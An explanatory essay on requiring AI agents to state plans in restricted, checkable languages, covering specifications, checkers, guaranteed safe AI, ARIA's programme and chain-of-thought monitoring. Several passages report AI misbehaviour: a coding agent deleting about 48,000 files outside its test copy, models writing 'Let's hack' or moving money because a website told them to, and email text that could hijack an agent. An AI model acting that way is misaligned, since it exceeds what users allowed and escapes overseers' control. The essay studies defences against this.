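# Should Advanced AI Be Required to State Its Plans in a Restricted, Verifiable Language?

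## Plans, specifications and checkers

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are programs that send email, cancel bookings, edit files or steer a robot. Under the proposal, an agent would have to write its plan in a restricted language, one with a deliberately limited vocabulary and grammar, before acting. A program would then check the plan against rules that people have approved, and the agent could go ahead only if the plan passed.

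In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would decide what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that a strategy would reach its goal. Interest in this approach has revived because language models now produce plans for almost anything, with no guarantee that the plans are safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) found 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 that bear on how to state rules for language-model agents, check their plans and enforce the result.

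### One request, written three ways

*Guardians of the Agents*, a 2025 article in ACM Queue by the computer scientist Erik Meijer, contains a small example that introduces nearly all the concepts. A user asks an agent to delete two files, foo.txt and bar.txt. The agent has a tool, delete_file, that accepts either a file name or a pattern. In a pattern, an asterisk stands for any run of characters, so "*.txt" matches every text file.

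A plan is a sequence of actions, possibly with branches, that a system commits to before acting. In ordinary English the agent's plan might read:

> I'll get rid of those two text files for you.

Anyone who has followed the conversation understands the instruction "get rid of those two." A program has more trouble, because "those two" depends on something earlier in the conversation and "get rid of" could mean erasing the files or moving them to the trash.

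The same plan in controlled English is stiffer:

> Delete the file "foo.txt". Delete the file "bar.txt". After the plan, the file "foo.txt" does not exist and the file "bar.txt" does not exist.

A controlled natural language is a version of a language such as English with a fixed vocabulary and fixed grammar rules. Kuhn (2015), in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, adds that it must keep enough of its base language for ordinary speakers to understand much of it. Some of these languages are as precise as formal logic, but others remain ambiguous, so a sentence in a controlled language can still have more than one meaning.

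Every well-formed statement in a formal language has one mathematically defined meaning. In a simplified form of Meijer's notation, the plan becomes two steps and a condition.

```
delete_file("foo.txt")
delete_file("bar.txt")

ensures: foo.txt ∉ fileSystem ∧ bar.txt ∉ fileSystem
```

The symbol ∉ means "is not in" and ∧ means "and". The last line is a postcondition, a condition that must hold after the steps have run. It is also a small specification, a formal statement of what a plan must achieve or must never do. The agent writes the steps, but people must write or at least approve the specification, because otherwise the agent would set the standard its own plan is checked against.

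### What the checker does, and the missing condition

A checker is a program that decides whether a plan satisfies a specification. It does this without running the plan, so it needs a world model, a formal description of how actions change the world. Here the world model consists of a single contract for the deletion tool. Meijer's first version of that contract guarantees that every file matching the pattern is gone afterwards:

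```
delete_file(pattern)
ensures: ∀ file :: file ∈ glob(pattern) ⇒ file ∉ fileSystem
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ⇒ means "implies", and glob(pattern) is the set of files that match the pattern.

Now suppose the agent submits a different plan with only one step, delete_file("*.txt"). Meijer suggests that a model might well choose this plan because it is shorter. Under the contract, every file that matches "*.txt" will be gone. Both foo.txt and bar.txt match, so the postcondition holds and the checker accepts the plan, even though it also deletes every other text file. Meijer does not blame the model, because it met exactly the specification it was given.

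A checker that applies contracts strictly accepts the reckless plan but rejects the careful two-step one. After the first step, the checker can conclude that foo.txt is gone. The contract for the second step guarantees that bar.txt is gone but contains nothing about foo.txt, so it doesn't rule out that deleting bar.txt brought foo.txt back. The checker therefore cannot prove the postcondition.

This is a case of the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes identified in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a red object in a house. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. If the formal description contains only the facts that painting sets an object's colour and moving sets its position, nothing rules out that the move changed the colour, so nobody can derive that the object is still blue. The obvious repair is to write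 down every property that each action leaves unchanged, which takes almost M × N extra statements for M actions and N properties.

Programmers have an easier fix, the frame condition, which limits what an action may change, so everything else must stay the same. A tutorial for OpenJML, a tool that checks Java programs against specifications, gives an example with two counters, both set to zero. A routine adds one to the first counter, but the checker cannot prove that the second is still zero. The proof succeeds once the programmer adds a line listing the first counter as the only thing the routine may change. *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (2012), a paper on specifications for everyday programming, uses the same device because a routine usually affects a handful of things and listing all the rest is tedious. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the technical frame problem as more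 or less solved. Frame conditions therefore take little effort, provided that somebody remembers to include them.

The file example needs two of them. Meijer adds one to the tool, to the effect that files which do not match the pattern stay as they were, and concludes that the "*.txt" plan now fails. Strictly, that addition is not enough. The task as a whole still demands only that foo.txt and bar.txt be gone, and the "*.txt" plan still delivers that. The task needs its own frame condition:

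```
ensures: ∀ file :: file ∉ {foo.txt, bar.txt} ⇒
         (file ∈ fileSystem ⇔ file ∈ old(fileSystem))
```

Here ⇔ means "exactly when" and old(fileSystem) is the set of files before the plan ran. In words, every file other than these two exists afterwards exactly when it existed before. Take a third file, notes.txt. The "*.txt" plan removes it, the condition demands that it survive, and the plan fails. Working through the four combinations gives these verdicts:

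| Frame condition on | Plan "*.txt" | Plan with two named deletions |
|---|---|---|
| neither | passes | fails |
| the tool only | passes | passes |
| the task only | fails | fails |
| both | fails | passes |

Only the last row matches what the user wanted. The condition on the task excludes the bad plan, and the condition on the tool allows the good one.

### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a plan satisfies its specification, while validation means judging whether the specification captures what people want. Verification worked correctly when the "*.txt" plan passed, but the specification was faulty. Further proofs would not have exposed the fault, because every proof takes the specification as given.

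Validation is mostly human work. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts formal rules from a company's written policy, and people then inspect the drafts. They go through the policy clause by clause to check that each enforceable rule about changing data has a formal counterpart, and write the missing ones by hand. This inspection is worthwhile because a translation can be well formed but wrong. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into PDDL kept the meaning of the original. (PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard formal language for describing actions, their preconditions and their effects.) Those figures may not hold for other models or domains.

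Some researchers try to automate part of this work. *As You Wish* (2026), a paper on agricultural robots, addresses the problem that an agent can write a mission plan with flawless syntax that is not what the user meant. It has a second agent write the specification from the same request, without seeing the first agent's plan. If the plan fails the specification, at least one agent has misread the user. If the plan passes, that is weaker evidence that both understood the user, because both run on Anthropic's Claude models and could share a misreading.

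Even a specification that captures the user's wishes protects only what the world model contains. *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* proposes calling a postcondition and its frame condition complete if they fix exactly one final state for each starting state. The repaired file specification is complete in this sense for the list of files, but the model contains nothing else. If the agent also had an editing tool, a plan that erased the contents of all the other files would satisfy the specification, because their names would still be on the list.

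The world model can also be false. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted some 48,000 working files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, *'I broke something'*, TechRadar, 2026). According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to make and test its fixes on copies and to leave the original working environment alone, which is a frame condition in ordinary language. However, the test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, entries that look like folders but point to another place on the computer. The agent took them for real folders and followed them into the live files (SC Media UK, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*). It removed about 55,550 files, of which only some 7,300 were due for deletion. If a checker's world model also treated junctions as ordinary folders,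 a formal plan for the clean-up would have passed, frame condition included, because in that model nothing outside the copy changes.

### What a language can say, and who can follow it

Expressivity is the range of things that can be said in a language. Checkability is how far a machine can decide questions about statements in the language, and how much computation that takes. Kuhn's classification rates languages in five classes on each of four scales. English is in the top class for expressiveness and naturalness and the bottom class for precision and simplicity. Propositional logic, which joins whole statements with words like "and", "or" and "not", has the opposite rating on each scale.

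Designers of plan languages deliberately limit what plans can express. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) lets an agent write plans with only six forms of step, including tool calls, branches and loops. This restriction keeps every dependency between steps visible in the plan's text, so a program can check the plan before anything runs. Such a plan can't include an instruction like "stop if anything looks odd" until somebody defines what counts as odd.

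Comprehensibility, or how accurately people understand what a statement allows and forbids, is a separate property. A statement can be easy for a machine to check but also easy for a person to misread. For example, the first specification for the file task is one short line that a checker handles without difficulty, but a reader could easily take it to protect the other files, because when one person asks another to delete two files, both understand that the rest should stay. Conversely, "delete these two and leave everything else alone" is clear to anyone, but a checker can't use it until someone translates it.

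### What a rule could cover

Proposals to make AI state its plans differ in what they would constrain. The widest rule would cover the system's reasoning, meaning the text a model produces while working out what to do, including guesses and abandoned ideas. In the file example, this might include the thought that one pattern is quicker than two names. A rule about plans need not cover this reasoning. Soteria requires plans to be written in a small formal language but lets them include calls to a language model for unstructured reasoning.

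A rule could instead cover the stated intention, the system's own account of what it is trying to bring about. This account can differ from the plan. In Meijer's version of the "*.txt" plan, the step is described in English as deleting foo.txt and bar.txt, but the tool will receive the argument "*.txt", which is also what the checker uses. Since "*.txt" matches every file with that extension, someone who approved the step based on its description could be approving the deletion of files they didn't know about.

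Most of this debate concerns the plan itself, which has the advantage that a checker can examine its steps together. One of Soteria's test domains is an airline with two rules for cancelling a reservation: the agent must first confirm that the passenger has not flown any of the flights, and the booking must be less than a day old. In an example from He and colleagues, a plan looks up the reservation, works out its age and cancels or refuses accordingly, but never checks whether any of the flights have been flown. The checker finds this gap before the agent calls any tools, and returns a diagnosis so that the agent can repair the plan. Rules about the order of steps are well suited to temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. It is the most common formal basis in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, with 13 of the 38 studies.

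A monitor can also check each action when the agent attempts it and block the action if it breaks a specification. This is called runtime enforcement. It needs no complete plan, which suits agents that choose each step as they go, but as Dantas and colleagues point out, it cannot check actions that the agent has not yet generated. For example, if deleting foo.txt is permitted, the monitor will allow it even if the agent plans to copy the file to a backup in the next step, by which time the file will be gone.

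The last two can be combined, and how to combine them depends on whether the agent must follow the plan. In SPA it must, because once a plan has passed, a simple interpreter executes it and cannot add, drop or reorder steps. Soteria by default treats the plan as guidance, so the agent may depart from it, and a monitor checks every tool call against the rules and the record of earlier calls.

Meijer would require agents to prove that their planned actions are safe before they use tools to carry out any of them. The opposing view is that AI systems should remain free to state their plans in ordinary language, with people and other safeguards to catch what goes wrong. Under a middle position, agents would need a formal, checkable plan only for consequential actions, such as a large payment or an irreversible deletion.

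## The case for requiring checkable plans

Most supporters of a general requirement start from the fact that a proof can be extremely hard to find and still be easy to check. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can check a proof by going down the list and confirming each step, but to find one it may have to search an enormous number of candidates. In their manifesto *Provably safe systems*, the physicist Tegmark and the AI researcher Omohundro (2023) point out that this number grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If each symbol could take only two values, there would be about 10^30 strings of 100 symbols, and a blind search might have to try them all. A program that could split the task into two halves of 50 symbols would face only about 2 × 10^15 candidates. Checking takes time roughly proportional to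 the proof's length, however capable the program that found it. The checker can also be short; one for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, fits in 300 lines of Python.

Because of this asymmetry, nobody has to trust whatever found the proof. A careless or dishonest AI can submit a bad proof, but the checker will reject it. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." People have to understand the checker and the statement it checks, but they don't have to read the proof or understand how the AI works.

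This argument strictly applies to proofs, and a plan isn't a proof. A plan written in a rich language without a proof can be very hard to check. Supporters therefore want either a language so limited that a checker can check plans unaided, or plans that come with proofs of their safety. The computer scientist George Necula developed the second approach for software in the 1990s under the name proof-carrying code. Meijer points to a milder precedent in Java and .NET, two widely used programming platforms that check that code handles memory and data types properly before running it. Compulsory checks before execution are therefore already routine for a narrow set of properties.

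In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported how often AI could do the hard half of the work, writing a program and its proof, when a person wrote the specification. The AI succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. When the AI only had to write the proof for an existing program, success rose from 68 to 96 per cent within a year. A failed attempt doesn't endanger anyone, because the checker rejects it, but the agent then can't act. A general requirement would therefore also stop harmless plans whose proofs the AI couldn't find.

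### Generate, verify, then execute

Meijer applies the argument to an email assistant. The assistant has tools for fetching, summarising and sending mail, and a user asks it to fetch and summarise their emails. An ordinary agent would fetch the mail, read it and then decide what to do next. Meijer has the model write the whole plan first. In simplified notation it looks like this:

```
emails  = fetch_mail()
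summary = summarize_emails(emails)
return summary
```

The assistant fixes its plan before it reads any messages. This order matters because an email can contain text that a model mistakes for an instruction. Such text cannot add a step to a plan that is already fixed. Database programmers guard against a similar problem by keeping database commands strictly separate from the data that users type in.

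Next comes verification. Meijer's rule has a source, a sink and a condition. The source is whatever the fetching tool returns, the sink is the body of an outgoing message, and nothing may flow from source to sink if the recipient's address lies outside the company's own domain, valleysharks.com. A program can test this by reading the plan and following each value from step to step. The plan above contains no sending step, so it passes. Now suppose the model, for whatever reason, had written this instead:

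```
emails  = fetch_mail()
summary = summarize_emails(emails)
send_email(to = an outside address, body = summary)
return summary
```

The checker finds a path from the fetched mail through the summary to the body of a message addressed to someone outside the company, and rejects the plan before any tool runs. If the recipient were a colleague at valleysharks.com, the plan would pass. A separate program executes a plan only after it has passed.

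Some requests fit this scheme badly. If a user asks the assistant to reply to whoever sent the most recent message, the address is unknown until the assistant fetches the mail. The checker must then reject the plan or leave that condition for a runtime check. Meijer accepts that some checks will always have to wait, and compares them to Java's runtime check for whether a program is reaching past the end of a list. The summarising step is also outside the proof. A language model writes the summary, and the rule limits where it may go but does not guarantee that it is accurate.

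Checking a plan before it runs has a clear advantage over blocking bad actions as the agent attempts them when an early step can't be undone, as with the file deleted before its backup. The advantage is less clear in the email example. Meijer argues that by the time the agent tries to send the bad message, it has already retrieved and processed private mail, so some exposure has happened. That seems overstated, since the user asked the assistant to read the mail and a monitor that stops the message keeps the summary inside the company. Checking first also spares users a stream of permission pop-ups, which people soon learn to click through.

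Meijer's article inadvertently shows why the rule must be exactly right. The fetching tool is called fetch_mail in the plan but fetch_email in the rule. This slip is trivial in a magazine article, but a checker that matched names literally would find no source in the second plan and would approve it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The mailbox rule covers only tools and the text that passes between them. Many of the rules people care about most concern what happens afterwards, such as whether a car hits a pedestrian or a power grid stays up. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a checker would need for such rules. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper defines a guaranteed safe system by three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

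The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. It has to represent two kinds of uncertainty, because people can estimate the probability of some events but can only list the possible outcomes of others. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a proof that a violation never occurs, or an upper limit on the probability of one.

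For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked list of rules, in which a higher rule overrides a lower one when they conflict. The world model would cover the car's components, the weather, the road and the other people on it. Nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do, so the model can contain a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must show that the car is safe for every one of them. The wider the set, the fewer manoeuvres will pass. While the car drives, a monitor checks that the model's assumptions still hold. If they fail, a backup system with fewer rules to satisfy takes control, because switching off a moving car is not safe.

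Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale. World models range from none at all, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to models audited by experts or derived from physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of what people want. Verifiers range from informal testing to a proof short enough for a person to read. They consider a machine-checked proof sufficient, even if it is too long for a person to read, because people need to understand only the checker, which is the asymmetry argument again.

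The resulting guarantee is that, if the world behaves as the model describes, the chance of breaking the specification is no more than a stated figure. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for cases where the model may be wrong. If a plan has n steps, the proof is flawless, and the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε at each step, then the probability that the plan meets its specification in reality is at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand, this gives about 90 per cent for a plan of 100 steps but only 37 per cent for a plan of 1,000. These are lower limits, so the actual probabilities may be higher.

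The guarantee doesn't cover harms that the specification leaves out. It also reveals nothing about the AI's motives, which the scheme's designers regard as a strength. They don't restrict how the AI is built or require that anyone be able to interpret it, as long as the verifier can establish that the AI's output is safe.

### Contracts that machines enforce

Tegmark and Omohundro want to make proof a legal condition for using powerful AI. They call a system provably compliant if it provably meets a formal specification. They would build provable contracts, which are secure hardware that checks compliance before allowing an action, into drones, factories, DNA synthesis machines and the chips that run AI. Other contracts would set the rules for changing these contracts, for instance by specifying a voting procedure.

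Tegmark and Omohundro model their proposal on the regulation of medicines. A drug company must convince government-appointed experts that its product is safe before selling it. An AI developer would likewise have to show that a system meets standards set by society, but the hardware would enforce them. The law would require makers of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it won't run any code without a proof of compliance. This goes well beyond checking plans. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful systems people deploy will no longer be neural networks, because neural networks are too messy to verify. AI would discover useful methods, and people would run them as ordinary, verified programs. But they also want to require opaque AI systems to prove that the actions they recommend are safe, which is close to Meijer's proposal.

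Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, argues that such contracts will have to do much of what liability law does now. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can think about as well as people in all areas.) Liability deters companies because victims can sue them. It fails if nobody can tell whose system caused the harm, which can happen because anyone can download an open model, alter it and run it anonymously. Omohundro also rejects the common proposal to have a person approve each important decision, because he thinks people are too slow and a capable AI could deceive, bribe or blackmail them. He proposes that people write the contract and a checker enforce it. The AI proposes an action together with a proof, and the contract carries out the action if and only if the proof is valid.

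The checker he mentions has 708 lines rather than 300, but one person could still read it. The contracts would be much longer. Omohundro reports that a formal version of a text tends to be four to ten times the size of the informal original, and he expects formalising safety rules across engineering, economics and other fields to take an enormous amount of work. He hopes that AI will do most of the translation and that bodies such as NIST, the US standards agency, will publish contracts for many users to share. People would still have to validate each translation.

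### How ARIA changed course

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its founding director, David Dalrymple, was also first author on the guaranteed safe AI paper. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's behaviour and keep that behaviour within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help to write the world model and search for proofs, and a formally verified checker would test the results.

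Dalrymple wanted demonstrations in areas such as electricity grids and supply chains to produce a global scientific consensus that would make it rational for rival countries and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside gatekeepers. In his game-theory analysis, no player wants to hold back if doing so takes decades and brings little profit in the meantime. But if the wait is less than 15 years and the profit is more than 5 per cent of the value that unconstrained AI would bring, he argued, the situation becomes a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others cooperate too. He estimated that people at the time expected 30 years and 3 per cent, and hoped that a successful programme would change this to 13 years and 6 per cent.

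In November 2025 ARIA stopped the programme's machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected. A dedicated team to train AI for the gatekeeper now seemed much less valuable, because ordinary models would soon have many of the same abilities. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing and checking formal models instead. Dalrymple also suggested a new demonstration, a formally verified firewall for internet-connected infrastructure.

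ARIA later cancelled the next round of its grid and supply-chain work and turned to cybersecurity. The earlier demonstrations were meant to give people safer access to AI than a general-purpose chat interface does. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann had taken over as director by the end of April 2026 (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026). In her revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme would instead concentrate on making society more resilient. It has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

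The technical design has barely changed. Ammann still wants world models, specifications and certificates, with AI doing the search and a small, trusted checker judging the result. Grid balancing and supply chains are still among the eventual uses. Resilience was already part of Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, which included defending society against AI that had escaped control. But the programme no longer relies on persuading governments and companies to make the gatekeeper a condition of deployment, because a verified firewall protects its owner even if the AI attacking it has never had to prove anything.

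### Logic, world models and politics

The most secure premises behind a general requirement are the logical ones. A sound checker won't accept a proof of something that doesn't follow from the axioms, however intelligent the prover. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call proof "the only path" to controllable AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that holds in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They argue that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated in some way, and a capable AI may find that way.

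A machine that the axioms describe completely is either unsafe or provably safe. Either some sequence of events leads to a forbidden state, or a list of all the reachable states proves that none does. But that list may be too long to write down. A single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, roughly a 1 followed by 2,466 zeros. A system can be safe and have no proof that anyone could ever write down, so the lack of a known proof is weak evidence of a flaw. The theorem supports demanding proofs where they are feasible, but not the much stronger claim that they are "the only path".

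The premises about the world model are weaker. Tegmark (2023), in an earlier talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, uses "provable" to mean that the laws of physics rule out the harm. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubts that such a proof is feasible and adds that it might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. But Dalrymple and colleagues fairly point out that current physics is extremely accurate in the conditions where AI operates, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. A more serious difficulty, which they raise in a footnote, is that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure.

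They also answer the broader objection that the world is too complex to model. An AI that could threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, they reason, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But they concede that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or interpretability, and their argument doesn't show that people could read and audit a sufficiently accurate model. Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety, including testing, depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit so that others can challenge them.

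Ammann cites HACMS, a US military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs didn't cover. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft of his plan posted online under the name davidad, Dalrymple expected that if one of his main hypotheses was false, people would find out before deployment. This is plausible for a failure to find proofs, which everyone would notice. It is much less plausible for an error in the world model, such as treating Windows junctions as ordinary folders, because the checker would make the same mistake.

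The political premises have fared worst. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that certificates will help rivals to cooperate, since each side could check the other's proofs without trusting the other, much as inspections support nuclear treaties. But an outsider also needs a reason to believe that the proof belongs to the system that is actually running, which Ammann lists as an unsolved problem. Formal checking also costs more than having no safety system, as Max von Hippel, a supporter who co-founded a company in this field, admits in *Proofs, Not Prayers*. He adds that when models are openly available, customers as well as developers need to be convinced to use it. Tegmark and Omohundro would remove that choice by building the requirement into hardware, but this works only if every maker of powerful chips adopts the same standard.

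Meijer's email check doesn't require such an agreement, because a company that imposes it on its own assistant will benefit even if its competitors don't do the same.

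## The case for leaving AI free to use ordinary language

A person can oppose a general requirement and still welcome narrow checks like Meijer's email rule. Opponents doubt that a general requirement would work against the harms that motivate it, such as engineered viruses and mass deception, because nobody can yet describe these precisely enough for a checker. Some also think that ordinary language gives overseers information that a formal plan leaves out, or that capable machines need a richer language rather than a more restricted one.

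### Harms that nobody can specify

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the landing software would not fail because of bugs in its code. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, points out that this guarantee did not cover any other cause of failure, such as a short circuit in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. On those figures, flawless software would cut the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

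Dickson thinks the gap is far wider for the harms that supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope to rule out. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person, he argues, scientists would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which researchers chose for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need detailed data about the body's initial state. When scientists at Google mapped one-millionth of a human brain, the map filled 1,400 terabytes, so a map of a whole brain at the same resolution would fill about 1.4 billion terabytes.

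Misinformation looks even harder to model. A user can post a chatbot's reply online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the model's builders can't know whose minds to include. They would also have trouble writing the specification, since a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

A checker could still pass a DNA order or a chatbot's reply under a specification that leaves most of this out. The pass would be correct, but someone who saw only the word "verified" might stop looking for other dangers. Dickson offers no evidence that people respond to certificates this way.

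A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he demands far more than anyone proposed. One of the original examples was a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences, not a simulation of the human body. Omohundro favours a list of approved sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up. Either way, experts judge the harm beforehand and the machine only checks each sequence against the list. This resolves most of the difficulty with the DNA example, although a list of approved sequences would also block harmless new ones. But Dickson also quotes Dalrymple and colleagues, who hope more broadly to keep the risk from any given sequence below a set limit. That would require predictions about sequences nobody has studied.

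In the discussion that followed, Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He replied that engineers don't have to prove that arbitrary systems are safe, because they can design new ones with a proof in mind, and each branch of engineering already has formal models and design rules. He also cited a forecast that AI would match people with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026. AI has since passed that mark, which should make proofs much easier to get. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs. He thought the bottleneck was modelling and specification, and he saw little sign that AI would transform those soon.

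Another commenter doubted that engineers derive those models from fundamental physics. Someone who knew only the basic laws and had never seen water freeze could not work out how it freezes under pressure. Engineers therefore mostly rely on measurements and build in wide margins for effects they can't predict.

A supporter of proof-carrying code supplied the hardest example. A proof can establish that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions at once. But suppose the program exchanges messages with servers on the internet, one of which runs an old version of MySQL, a common database system. That version has an undiscovered bug that a certain series of ordinary requests will trigger. Nobody can write a rule against that series, and the checker can't contain the code of every server the program might reach. A rule against affecting anything would be easy to write, but it would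 make the program useless.

Omohundro would apply the proof to the infrastructure instead of the agent's plan. He describes his aim as making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, which in this example would mean proving that no series of requests can break the database. He concedes that the transition may bring great hardship and loss of life, because older systems will remain open to attack in the meantime. Checking the agent's plan would not protect those systems from a bug that nobody knows about.

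None of this makes an English plan safer than a formal one. A person reading a plan can object for a reason nobody wrote down in advance, which a checker can't do, but the fatal series of database requests would look innocent to a human reader too. The argument is stronger as a warning against assuming that a plan is safe because it passed the check. Hatfield-Dodds takes roughly this view in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks proofs about the effects of DNA would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, but he broadly supports using AI to write verified software, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

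### Languages richer than English

A restricted language lets an agent express less than it could in English. Drexler (2021) argues in *Language for Intelligent Machines* that capable machines should be able to express more. He reasons that to match people's intellectual competence, machines must make written contributions to collective knowledge that are worth keeping, and that they should use a medium that goes beyond words.

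In his longer report, *QNRs*, Drexler objects to natural language's "impoverished syntax" and to a vocabulary that suits neural networks badly. A network learns through many tiny adjustments, but a word like "delete" cannot be adjusted slightly, only swapped for another word. He would replace words with embeddings, lists of numbers that training can adjust very finely, and sentence structure with graphs that record how the embeddings relate to one another. An embedding can also capture things that would take paragraphs to describe, such as an image. He calls the result quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs, and argues that they can be more expressive than natural language and easier to compute with.

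If Drexler is right, a plan language with only six forms of step could discard much of what a capable agent knows. An agent might recognise that a file resembles someone's only copy of a manuscript but be unable to say so in its plan.

However, Drexler finds English too poor as well, so his argument gives little support to people who want AI to keep using it. His remedy also creates a problem, because people can't read lists of numbers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that models that reason in numerical form might not put any of their thoughts into words, leaving overseers with nothing to read. Representations that are easier to compute with also aren't necessarily easier to check. A program can quickly work out that the embeddings for "delete" and "archive" are close together, but a rule against deletion depends on the difference between the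 two actions. One reader of Drexler's proposal also noted that learned representations tend to drift over time, so a checker's interpretation of them could go out of date.

Requiring the restricted language only for plans largely avoids this dispute. An agent could reason in any medium, but to delete a file it must eventually give a tool the file's exact name, and it can state that name in its plan beforehand.

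### Reasoning that overseers can already read

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, in something close to ordinary language before they answer or act. Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, want developers to preserve it because an automated monitor can read it and flag signs of trouble. Bengio, one of them, also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, so a person can support both approaches.

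A chain of thought can include the reason for a step, which a formal plan usually lacks. Korbak and colleagues cite cases in which misbehaving models wrote "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A formal plan would show only the transfer, and a checker would pass it if the rules allowed payments to that account.

Models write such things down partly because they tend to reason in words even when they don't have to, and partly because hard tasks require it. The requirement comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, which passes each word or word fragment up through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes a word and then reads it in again. A task that needs more successive steps than the stack can hold therefore forces the model to write down some of its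 working, much as most people need paper for a long multiplication. Korbak and colleagues accept that this record may still omit the incriminating parts, or use words in a sense that people can't decode.

Developers could easily lose this record. The simplest form of training rewards a reasoning model only for its final answer, which puts little pressure on its chain of thought to look good. If developers also trained the chain of thought directly, for instance to make it shorter or fit a certain style, it might reflect less faithfully how the model reaches its decisions. Training a model to do all its reasoning in a formal language would carry this risk.

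A rule that covered only plans would be much safer, but it might still do some harm. The same network produces the reasoning and the plan, so training that shapes one may also change the other. Rewards can also do damage by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another cause of reasoning that monitors can't rely on.

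Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, publish the results and act on them. A developer might, for example, go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes harder to monitor during training. They make no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users, because this could pressure developers to make it look safe. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) builds on the idea of publishing results by proposing an indicator for each of five conditions on which monitoring depends.

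### Training models to write checkable text

Readable reasoning is largely a by-product of current training methods, but developers could also aim for text that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school arithmetic problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the answers right. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer until they were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

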